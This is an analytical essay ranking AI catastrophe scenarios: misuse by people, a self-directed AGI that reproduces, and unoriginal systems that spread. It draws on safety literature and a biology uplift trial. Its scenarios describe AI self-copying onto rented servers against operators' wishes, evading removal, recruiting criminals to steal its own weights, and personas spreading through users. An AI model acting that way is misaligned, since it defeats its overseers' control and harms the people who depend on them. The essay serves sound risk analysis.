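# Which AI catastrophe deserves the most concern: misuse by selfish people, a self-directed AGI that reproduces, or unoriginal systems that spread

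## The three scenarios and what separates them

Artificial intelligence (AI) could contribute to a catastrophe in several ways, and people who study the subject disagree about which most deserves attention. People with selfish or destructive aims could use powerful systems. A generally capable AI could pursue its own aims and make more copies of itself than anyone can remove. Systems with little inventiveness could also spread so widely, as self-copying programs or ordinary products, that they do great harm without anyone intending it. These scenarios call for different precautions, since screening customers does not stop an AI with its own aims, and making an AI perfectly obedient does not stop a tyrant from misusing it.

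An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs into predictions, text, pictures or actions. Most models today learned to do this from data, while older software follows rules that programmers wrote. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called *weights*, that set how strongly the parts of the model's network affect one another. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights of their models for anyone to download. These models are called *open-weight*, and their developers cannot take them back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a model from a *system*. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds a chat interface, content processing and web access. An *agent*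 is a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no agreed threshold. Bengio and colleagues require human-level performance or better on all or almost all cognitive tasks. In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for a system that performs at the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A somewhat lower threshold is enough for comparing catastrophes, namely an AI that matches skilled humans across most intellectual work, including work its makers did not have in mind.

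*Alignment* is a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms, and *misalignment* is the opposite tendency. In the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, the intentions may be those of the developer, the user, a community or society as a whole. Much confusion about AI risk comes from switching between these meanings.

### The scenarios

In *misuse*, people do harm with an AI system that does what they ask. Shah and colleagues define the word more narrowly, as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. That definition suits a company protecting its own product, but it excludes harmful orders from the developer or from a government with power over the developer. The wider definition includes these orders, so it covers two forms of misuse, which *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023)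 calls "bottom-up" and "top-down".

In their deliberately vague story of the bottom-up form, a start-up shares a biological design model with approved researchers, and somebody leaks it within weeks. An extremist group that has tried for years to make a deadly virus, but lacked the skill, uses the leaked model to succeed, and millions die.

The top-down form would lead to *power concentration*, in which a few people gain lasting control over the rest because they control the strongest AI systems. For example, a president might control the only data centre that can run his country's strongest model and, over a few years, hand the model tax collection, policing and military planning. If he then cancelled an election, the clerks and officers who might once have refused to go along would no longer be doing the work. *Five Worlds of AI*, an essay by Aaronson and Barak that sketches five possible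 futures, describes one called "AI-Dystopia" in which people lose this power to refuse or subvert orders. Hendrycks and colleagues add that regimes have often fallen when a dictator died, and that an AI would be hard to "kill".

The *self-directed AGI that reproduces* has to meet three conditions. It must be an AGI, and it must be self-directed, meaning that it chooses its own subgoals and acts on them over long periods without step-by-step instruction. It must also have a *reproductive drive*, a stable tendency to choose actions because they lead to more copies of itself. Being able to copy itself doesn't count as a reproductive drive, and neither does copying itself on an operator's orders. Suppose a shipping company puts an AGI in charge of its routes and contracts. Nobody mentions copying, but the AGI starts a second copy on rented servers, then a hundred, because more copies get more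 done. When the company cuts the budget, copies it doesn't know about keep running on money they earn themselves. They outbid people for chips and electricity and work around every attempt to remove them.

The fear of a self-directed AGI that reproduces is narrower than the fear of losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues define a loss-of-control scenario as one in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. A single machine that never copied itself could cause that. In Aaronson and Barak's "Paperclipalypse" scenario, AIs end humanity out of hostility or indifference, which doesn't require a drive to reproduce either. Adding a condition can't make a scenario more likely, so the reproducing AGI is at most as likely as loss of control in general. Anyone who ranks it first has to show that AGI is likely to reproduce or that reproduction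 would make the outcome much worse.

An *unoriginal spreading system* multiplies or becomes very widely adopted while producing little that is new. The phrase "viral without originality" has two possible readings, the first of which is self-copying software. For example, a hobbyist might, as a joke, write a program that contains a small language model and copies itself from machine to machine. It uses no trick that security firms haven't seen before, but it returns faster than staff can clear it and jams payment and hospital networks for weeks.

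Catastrophe could also come from imitative models in general use. Employers, courts, newsrooms and ministries all come to draft with the same two or three models, whose answers are passable and fairly close to the average of their training data. After some years, few people can do the work unaided, and thousands of decisions rest on a mistaken assumption that the models share. Bengio and colleagues call the eventual result "passive loss of control", in which over-reliance on AI for decisions and other important functions undermines human control. In this scenario, the models spread because people install and pay for them, without any copy escaping.

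### What counts as original

In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the philosopher Margaret Boden defines creativity as "the ability to generate novel, and valuable, ideas". She distinguishes psychological novelty, which is new to the person who produces it, from historical novelty, which is new to everyone, as far as anyone knows. Her example in *Creativity in a Nutshell* is a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* but compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The idea is creative because it is new to her, even though Shakespeare had it first.

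The historical sense of originality is the useful one for judging danger, because defenders can prepare for what the world already knows, perhaps with a vaccine, a patch or a filter. So *originality* here means producing ideas or methods that are new to the world and useful, including to somebody with bad purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a case that involved both kinds of novelty. In 2022 researchers turned a drug-design system towards toxic molecules, and it generated 40,000 candidates within six hours. Some were known chemical weapons such as VX, which don't count as original in the historical sense. Others were new molecules, which would count if they worked as predicted.

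However, a system's lack of originality protects people less than it seems to, because harm usually doesn't require originality. An old fraud still works on a person who has never heard of it, and an old exploit still works on a computer that nobody has updated.

### Three questions that sort the cases

The three scenarios differ in where the harmful aim lies (in a person, in the machine, or nowhere), what makes the system multiply, and whether the harm requires inventiveness. An aim counts as harmful here if pursuing it does the damage, so even an indifferent AGI with no wish to hurt anyone can have one.

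| Scenario | Where the harmful aim lies | What makes the system multiply | Does the harm need inventiveness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse: many people gain destructive skills | In a person | People's access | Not always; a known method in new hands can be enough |
| Misuse: a few people control the strongest systems | In a person | The owners' orders | Very little; obedience on a large scale is enough |
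| Self-directed AGI that reproduces | In the machine | Its own choice | Probably; it must get past people who are trying to stop it |
| Unoriginal spread: self-copying software | Nowhere | Copying that nobody steers | No |
| Unoriginal spread: imitative models in general use | Nowhere | Adoption that nobody steers | No |

The three scenarios differ mainly in where the aim lies, and this difference matters in practice. Shah and colleagues also group risks by which actor, if any, has bad intent, because defences against a hostile human differ a great deal from defences against a hostile machine. They warn that mixed cases are common. For example, a misaligned AI might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights.

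### Hard cases

A single event can involve both misuse and one of the other scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues classify the deliberate release of AI agents as malicious use. Their example is ChaosGPT, an open-source project that appeared a month after GPT-4 and turned that model into an agent with instructions that included "destroy humanity". It compiled research on nuclear weapons and sent some tweets, but got no further. Had it succeeded, it would have been carrying out its maker's request, which makes it a case of misuse. But if a criminal releases a self-copying program to extort a ransom from one bank, then loses control of it and it reaches a thousand hospitals, only the ransom is misuse. He never asked for the program to attack the hospitals, and arresting him does not help them. That part of the damage belongs to unoriginal spread, or to self-directed AGI if the program were capable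 enough to have plans of its own. An estimate of the total risk should divide such an event between the two headings rather than count all of it under both, though the easiest time to stop it may well be before release, when the precautions against misuse apply.

A dictator whose AI obeys him perfectly is a plain case of misuse on the wide definition, but published definitions classify him differently. If he owns the developer, nothing his system does goes against the developer's intent, so his case is neither misuse nor misalignment as Shah and colleagues define them. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), lists power concentration among systemic risks. Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015) puts an AI that works exactly as its makers wish, but that another society regards as malevolent, under design mistakes.

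The disagreement is mostly about the word "aligned". The dictator's AI is aligned with its user but misaligned with nearly everyone else. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that a misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, that an aligned one creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly make such misuse more likely. They think techniques without this side effect are possible in principle. To classify the dictator's case as misuse, it is enough that the aim is his and the AI adds none of its own.

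Some chatbot personas seem to spread by persuading users to post text that recreates them. In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) examined hundreds of Reddit accounts, possibly thousands, and described chatbot characters whose users had begun to post on their behalf. Some posts carried "seeds", short prompts meant to produce a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Others carried "spores", stored information that lets a particular character reappear. Lopez tried a few seeds, and they worked about half the time. She found almost no such cases before January 2025 and a sharp rise at the start of April, mostly among users of ChatGPT 4o. Her evidence is one person's reading of public posts, which is good evidence that this happens but a poor guide to how often.

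Accounts differ on where the aim lies in this case. Lopez takes the persona to be the agent and the model underneath to be its substrate. A later essay, *Persona Parasitology*, locates the *replicator*, the thing that gets copied and whose features affect how often, in the pattern of text, and treats the persona as something like a symptom. A persona could then sincerely profess goodwill while the pattern that produces it spreads at its users' expense. This view has the advantage that nobody needs to find out what a persona really wants. Commenters on the essay doubted that the text had much effect. One argued that training produces such behaviour directly, with no reproduction in the biological sense. Another thought that new cases had stopped forming at scale once 4o was gone, which would suggest that the cause was the habits of one model more than a text that spreads. A commenter who rechecked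 the cases they had originally tracked found only about half still active.

No party to this dispute claims that the persona is an AGI, so the closest scenario is unoriginal spread, with users doing the copying. But if Lopez is right, even that scenario fits badly, because a system well short of AGI would have something like an aim to reproduce, and the table has no row for that.

If one faulty model advised every hospital and its fault harmed one patient in 10,000, a hospital that treats 20,000 patients a year would see two cases and might put them down to bad luck. Across 5,000 hospitals of that size, the fault would harm 10,000 patients a year, and a patient who went elsewhere for a second opinion would get the same model again. Shah and colleagues would call each bad recommendation a "mistake", harm that a system causes without realising it, like an agent that burns out a power line because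 it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They expect severe harm from mistakes to be much less likely than from misuse or misalignment, partly because ordinary safety practice already makes severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. That comparison seems to understate the risk from machines in one respect, because copies of a model all make the same error, while different doctors make different ones. The case belongs to unoriginal spread because wide adoption turns the fault into a disaster. If an insurer had the model steer patients away from costly treatment, the case would be misuse instead.

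### How other classifications divide the risks

Hendrycks and colleagues sort catastrophic risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), AI races (structural), organisational risks (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Malicious use covers both forms of misuse. The rogue AI category includes the self-directed AGI but is much broader, because a rogue AI need not reproduce. They have no separate category for unoriginal systems that spread, and they place growing dependence on AI systems and evolutionary pressure among those systems under AI races.

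Grey and Segerie classify AI risks by who or what is primarily responsible. Humans are responsible for misuse and the AI system for misalignment, while systemic risk arises when AI becomes part of larger social and economic systems, without any single actor intending the result. Bengio and colleagues use similar categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Imitative models in general use fit easily under systemic risk. Self-copying software does not belong to any one category. Grey and Segerie treat autonomous replication as a dangerous capability that could contribute to several kinds of risk.

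The oldest of these schemes, Yampolskiy's, sorts dangerous AI by how it became dangerous (on purpose, by mistake, through its environment or independently) and by whether this happened before or after deployment. He concluded that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, since a designer can build every other defect into it. This only partly supports putting misuse first, because it concerns how bad such a system could be, not how many people would build one or how often they would succeed.

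Races and accidents are the largest omissions from the three scenarios. Hendrycks and colleagues define a race as competition that pushes states and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them. Their organisational risks are accidents like the one that destroyed the Challenger space shuttle, as well as leaks and thefts of AI systems. Grey and Segerie place both outside their main categories and call them "risk amplifiers", which make every other risk more likely and more severe. That is a fair reason not to rank them alongside the three scenarios, since it makes little sense to rank a cause against its effect. For example, a race can cause misuse by leading a company to skimp on security.

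The three scenarios do not cover every AI catastrophe. Two armies with automated weapons could slide into a war that neither government wanted, before any human had time to step in, a danger Hendrycks and colleagues discuss at length. Such a war would not require a reproducing AGI or a system that spreads like a virus. The scenarios also leave out mass unemployment and a misaligned AGI that never copies itself. Such gaps are normal, since Grey and Segerie cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many would not fit cleanly into any single category. But the gaps mean that the most concerning of the three scenarios may not be the worst thing AI could cause.

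## What it means for a risk to deserve the most concern

Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about which risk deserves the most concern, because "most concern" can mean at least four things. The most concerning scenario might be the most likely one, the one that would do the most damage if it happened, or the one with the largest *expected loss*, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. It might also be the one where extra effort would do the most good, measured as the expected loss multiplied by the share of it that the effort would remove. The word "risk" is ambiguous too. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) lists four uses of it: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its probability times its consequences.

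Each measure suits a different decision. A hospital choosing which emergency to rehearse first may care mostly about likelihood, while an engineer designing a last line of defence has to think about the worst case. A government with another billion to spend and a graduate choosing a career both need the fourth measure, because they want to know what difference their money or work would make.

That difference depends partly on how many people already work on the problem. *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, an article by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, splits the good that an extra unit of resources does into three factors. *Scale* is how much better solving the problem would make the world. *Solvability* is the share of the problem that doubling the effort would solve. *Neglectedness* is how little effort already goes into the problem. Returns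 diminish because people take the best opportunities first. 80,000 Hours thinks returns are most likely logarithmic, which means that each doubling of effort achieves about as much as the one before. If ten people work on one problem and 10,000 on another, ten newcomers double the effort on the first and add a thousandth to the second. If the problems are equally large and solvable, the newcomers do several hundred times more good on the first.

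Neglect is a reason for more concern about a risk only if people neglect it for bad reasons. They may have a good reason, such as that nobody knows what to do about it. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) gives one bad reason that applies to global disasters, which is that each country tends to spend too little on safety because it benefits from a safer world whether or not it paid.

### An example with invented numbers

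Suppose there are three risks, A, B and C. They don't stand for the three AI scenarios, and all the numbers are invented. "Loss" is the share of the world's value that would disappear if the event happened. The last two columns show what the same amount of extra effort would achieve against each risk.

| Risk | Chance | Loss if it happens | Expected loss | Share of expected loss removed | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
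| A | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 20% | 0.02% |
| B | 2% | 100% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| C | 50% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 10% | 0.025% |

C is the most likely of the risks, but B is the worst, with an expected loss eight times C's. The extra effort still does slightly more good against C, because it would remove only 1% of B. If it removed 1.3%, B would come first. 80,000 Hours regards solvability as typically the hardest of its factors to score, so C's lead is too narrow to be persuasive.

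The order changes if only permanent losses count. Suppose the world would recover fully from A and C but never from B. Then A and C count for zero, and B ranks first on every measure, even though the effort removes only a hundredth of it.

That result depends heavily on the assumption about recovery. C's loss of 0.5% might be an average over many possible outcomes, of which 249 in 250 are small setbacks and one is a total collapse with no recovery. The chance of that collapse would be 50% × 0.4%, or 0.2%. Effort that removed a tenth of that chance would gain 0.02%, the same as the effort against B. So a likely and fairly mild problem can deserve as much concern as the extinction-level one if it has a 1-in-250 chance of becoming permanent.

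### The weight of existential catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) argues that preventing one should be the main priority for anyone acting out of impersonal concern for humankind. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war also removes everybody who would have lived later. He believed most people would see the greater difference between peace and the first war.

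Bostrom then estimates that if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10^16 more lives of normal length are possible. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives in expectation. The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up and that a life counts the same whether or not the person already exists. Somebody who counts only people alive today would still think extinction terrible, but would see the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying as about 80 million more deaths, out of a population of some eight billion.

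Existential catastrophes also include outcomes that people survive. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, and Ord's examples include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. A tyrant with obedient AI could therefore cause an existential catastrophe while leaving most people alive.

The arithmetic gives strange results when the probabilities become tiny. Bostrom also considers a future with 10^52 lives, mostly of minds running on computers. Even if that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, cutting extinction risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth more than saving a billion lives for certain. Anyone who follows this reasoning without limit has to abandon almost any other work for a barely plausible way of saving the future. The reasoning also does little to rank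 the three AI scenarios, because each could conceivably end in extinction. The same enormous loss appears in every sum, so the ranking depends on probabilities far too small for anyone to estimate. Bostrom offers his principle of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe as a rule of thumb at best. It seems reasonable to weigh permanent losses far more heavily than temporary ones, but to count a scenario only if there is some positive argument that it could happen.

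Another objection is that talk of extinction draws attention away from people whom AI already harms, for example through discrimination. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, Bengio answers that nobody ignores future sea-level rise because climate change is causing droughts now, and that audits, tests and oversight help with both kinds of harm. This is a good answer for a regulator, who can write one law that covers both, but it works less well for a researcher, who has to divide limited time between them.

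### Why past frequencies don't settle the probabilities

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, and a similar method works for natural threats to humanity. Bostrom points out that people have lived with asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, so these are unlikely to wipe out humanity in the next hundred. New technology has no such record. A decade without a catastrophe is weak evidence of safety, because a catastrophe with a 0.2% chance each year would fail to happen in ten years about 98% of the time. Over a century, the same yearly chance adds up to about 18%. The yearly chance may also change, because the systems keep changing.

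Ordinary crimes committed with AI leave a record that helps in estimating how often people attempt misuse, but it is much less useful for estimating whether someone will one day use AI to kill millions.

Very low estimates can also mislead because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a study puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the study contains a serious mistake, and the disaster would have a 10% chance in that case, the possibility of a mistake alone contributes a one-in-10,000 chance of disaster, which is a hundred times the study's own figure.

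The probabilities in this field are judgements about how much confidence the evidence supports. Ord gives his own for many risks in his book *The Precipice*. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his warning that they are neither objective nor precise and aim only for the right order of magnitude. Such estimates could separate a 10% risk from a 0.1% risk, but could never tell A, B and C apart on the fourth measure. Bengio adds that "uncertain" does not mean "unlikely". When a scenario is broadly plausible but its details are unclear, he thinks people should work on the details before they dismiss it.

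### What precaution can justify

Some people respond to this uncertainty with the *precautionary principle*. In 2026 it came up in a dispute in the journal PNAS over "evolvable AI", meaning AI that can multiply, vary and pass its variations on. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry had warned about such AI, and the philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that they overstated how close the danger was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they cite the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Müller and colleagues go much further than the declaration by accepting only a policy that addresses the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion, because some experts think human society could collapse.

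Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that restrictions can kill people too. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil-fuel pollution. He also cites the countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine over blood clots, although Covid caused far more clots. Still, he allows that something like the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's "anti-catastrophe principle" may apply when the harm would be truly bad and irreversible. He would even ban the release of self-replicating AI agents into the wild, so the two sides are closer on policy than their tone suggests.

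Boudry's criticism applies more strongly to the worst-outcome rule than to the Rio wording. "Cost-effective" already requires comparing costs with benefits, so the declaration only removes one excuse for waiting. The worst-outcome rule requires no such comparison. It also can't rank the three scenarios, since some expert can describe a terrible ending for each. Bostrom makes a related point about *maximin*, the principle of choosing the option with the best worst case. Some chance of extinction always remains, so maximin implies that everyone should plan as if extinction were coming and enjoy the time left.

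Precaution can also make a different catastrophe more likely. Bengio takes seriously the worry that fear of extinction could lead to authoritarian governments that use AI to watch everyone. Precaution is probably easiest to justify when it starts with measures that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, such as testing and reporting, and adds stricter controls only after a warning sign. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, call for measurable signs so that regulators know when a system has become evolvable enough to justify controls.

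### When one event fits two scenarios

Whichever measure one uses, an event that fits two scenarios can enter the sum twice. Bengio's FAQ contains a poll that avoids this. It asks for the chance that a midsize company will be able to afford to build a superhuman AI within ten years. If so, it asks how likely somebody is to order such an AI to do something catastrophic, and how likely somebody is to instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. Finally it asks whether existing defences would hold. The answers combine like this:

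P(catastrophe) = P(built) × [1 − (1 − P(ordered)) × (1 − P(misaligned))] × [1 − P(defended)]

Suppose somebody answers 50%, 30%, 40% and 90%. The two middle answers add up to 70%, but if the two events are independent, both happen in 12% of cases, so the chance of at least one is 58%. The final result is then 2.9%, rather than the 3.5% that simple addition would give.

The formula gives the correct total but doesn't show which scenario the shared 12% belongs to. An event can be assigned by asking which safeguard would have stopped it. If screening users would have prevented it, it counts as misuse. If the users were harmless and only a change in the AI's own aims would have helped, it counts as self-directed AGI. If neither would have worked but patched computers or a second, different system would have, it counts as unoriginal spread.

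Sometimes either of two safeguards would prevent the same event. Suppose screening would stop 60% of some group of events and tighter control of the AI would independently stop 50%. Together they would stop 80%, because screening leaves 40% of the events and tighter control stops half of those. Anyone deciding what to fund next should count only the events a safeguard would stop that existing safeguards would not.

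How broadly each risk is defined also affects the comparison. Misuse is a much broader category than a reproducing AGI, which makes it more likely, other things being equal. But extra effort can look more valuable when a problem is defined narrowly. 80,000 Hours notes that "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", because malaria is an especially promising part of the larger problem. The same definition should also be used to measure both the size of a risk and the effort already going into it. Counting all computer security spending as effort against AI misuse, while counting only attacks that used AI as harm, would make misuse look far less neglected than it is.

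### Decisive and accumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh's main distinction is between two ways an existential catastrophe might come about. On the *decisive* hypothesis, it is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI. Such an AI reaches most of society's systems quickly, and every resource it gains makes it harder to stop. On the *accumulative* hypothesis, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that interact and wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock causes a collapse.

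She illustrates the accumulative path with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake material has ruined public debate, and surveillance is everywhere. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, so regional conflicts grow into wars. Stopping the cyberattack would still have left the world vulnerable to the next shock.

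Bales makes a similar argument about a *polycrisis*, in which interacting harms do much more damage together than they would separately. If he is right, ranking the scenarios by the damage each would do alone underestimates some of them. A society might recover easily from a week-long blackout if people believe official announcements, but struggle to recover if they don't. The extra damage comes from the combination, so adding it in full to both causes would count it twice. Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to explore.

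The accumulative hypothesis is weakest in explaining why the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as Covid showed. Interconnection explains why a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why nobody could rebuild afterwards, and the world did recover from Covid's disruption. Bostrom, who counts unrecovered collapse as a form of existential catastrophe, thinks that any plausible version must explain why recovery would fail. A lasting dictatorship might be one reason, because the people in charge would work to prevent recovery.

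The two paths also need different safeguards. Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. She wants separate bodies to guard against an accumulative one by monitoring their own sectors and sharing what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. The reproducing AGI best fits the decisive path and widely used imitative models fit the accumulative one, while misuse could follow either.

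## Misuse when many people gain destructive skills

In the bottom-up form of misuse, AI gives destructive skills to people who could not have acquired them alone. The argument for worrying about this most has four premises:

1. Some people want to cause harm on a massive scale.
2. A lack of skill now stops most of them.
3. AI can supply the skill.
4. Defences will not improve fast enough to make up for it.

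If all four are true, more people could carry out a devastating attack, and it becomes more likely that one of them will. None of them has to be powerful, and nobody has to build an AGI.

The premise that such people exist is hard to deny, though the other premises are more doubtful. Al-Qaeda and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. Bostrom writes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that both would probably have used them.

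### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nobody can put a ball back, because people can't un-invent things. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have the weapons. In the alternative history, anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could ban physics research or confiscate every pane of glass, but the secret would still get out, and some people would use it. Bostrom thinks many cities would be destroyed even if governments responded well. Nobody knew how hard bombs would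 be to make until physicists had done the research, so he attributes humanity's escape to luck.

Nick Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and no international body can reliably solve problems that need global cooperation. People's motives also vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

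An attack that does more damage can threaten civilisation even if fewer people are able to carry it out. It would take hundreds of attackers to devastate civilisation with bombs that each destroy one city, but only one group if a single release of a germ can kill billions. Bostrom imagines a germ that five semi-skilled people could make in a year, and thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years. If bombs were equally hard to make, most cities might survive. This is one reason biology gets so much attention in discussions of AI misuse.

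### How the chance grows with the number of people

Suppose that *n* people have the skill and that each has a probability *p* of carrying out a successful attack in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that none of them does so is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one attack is therefore:

P(at least one attack) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With an invented *p* of one in 10,000, the formula gives these results:

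| People with the skill | Chance of at least one attack in a year | Expected attacks in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

A good record among a small group of experts is weak evidence about a group a hundred times as large. This weakens the common objection that hardly anybody wants mass death, and that the biologists who already have dangerous skills don't use them to commit mass murder. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 experts have had the skill for 30 years, or 300,000 person-years, without a single such attack. If *p* in the formula were one in 100,000, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no attacks, so *p* is probably lower for these experts. But if AI then gave the skill to a million people, we would expect one attack a year even if *p* were only one in a million.

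The newcomers would also differ from the experts. Most people who study virology for ten years do it for peaceful reasons, and they work among colleagues who might notice something odd. Someone who asks an AI for help with a weapon is more likely to want one than these experts are, but is probably worse at the work. These differences push *p* in opposite directions, and nobody has good data on their size.

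The assumption of independence matters too. In the row with 10,000 people, suppose there is a 50% chance that a general defence stops every attack and a 50% chance that *p* is two in 10,000. The average *p* is the same as before, but the chance of at least one successful attack falls from 63% to 43%, because the attackers tend to succeed or fail together.

Defences lower *p*. If AI multiplies the number of capable people by ten while better defences cut each person's chance of success to a tenth, the total risk barely changes. So evidence that AI teaches people dangerous skills doesn't by itself show that the risk has gone up.

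### A laboratory trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether AI gives people biological skills. In the summer of 2025, the study gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. 76 randomly chosen participants could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group the techniques. The participants worked on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

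The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus commonly used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

The trial does not rule out that AI helped. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting novices' success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people succeeded that, by their estimate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

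Hong and colleagues' other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In an analysis added after the trial, they pooled all the tasks and estimated that the success rate with AI was about 1.4 times the rate without it, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. If the number of capable people in the table rose from 1,000 to 1,400, the yearly chance of an attack would rise from 9.5% to about 13%. At the top of the range, it would be 23%. But this calculation assumes that people who succeed at separate exercises are able to carry out an attack, and the participants were given a laboratory and materials.

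The trial also bears on the objection that biology depends on *tacit skill*, practical knowledge that people gain by watching and doing and can't easily put into words, such as how to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its biological attacks failed. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show somebody's hands at work. The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and Hong and colleagues think novices may lack the knowledge to notice such errors.

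However, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, a task Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it relies on tacit skill. The need for tacit skill may therefore be less of a barrier than many people assume, at least for some steps, and online videos may have lowered that barrier before AI did.

### What Anthropic reports about later models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old. Much of the evidence about newer models comes from their developers, who publish test results in *system cards*. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts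 whom a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. CB-1 is more relevant to the many-attackers argument.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, puts the model at CB-1 and below CB-2. The CB-1 finding is partly a precaution, since Anthropic admits that it's difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes. Anthropic takes the same approach to its less restricted products, treating Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It had already added special protections against helping with weapons when it released Claude Opus 4, one of the models in the trial, and described that decision as precautionary.

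On a test of virology questions that include images, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, while human experts averaged about 0.22. Such scores may not translate into much practical help for novices. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models that did well on similar tests in 2025 gave novices only modest help in the laboratory. Anthropic's biology experts gave Mythos 5.1 a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time. Reviewers also found that it gave wrong quantities and guessed at some figures. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others carried them forward, the same weakness that limited the novices in the trial.

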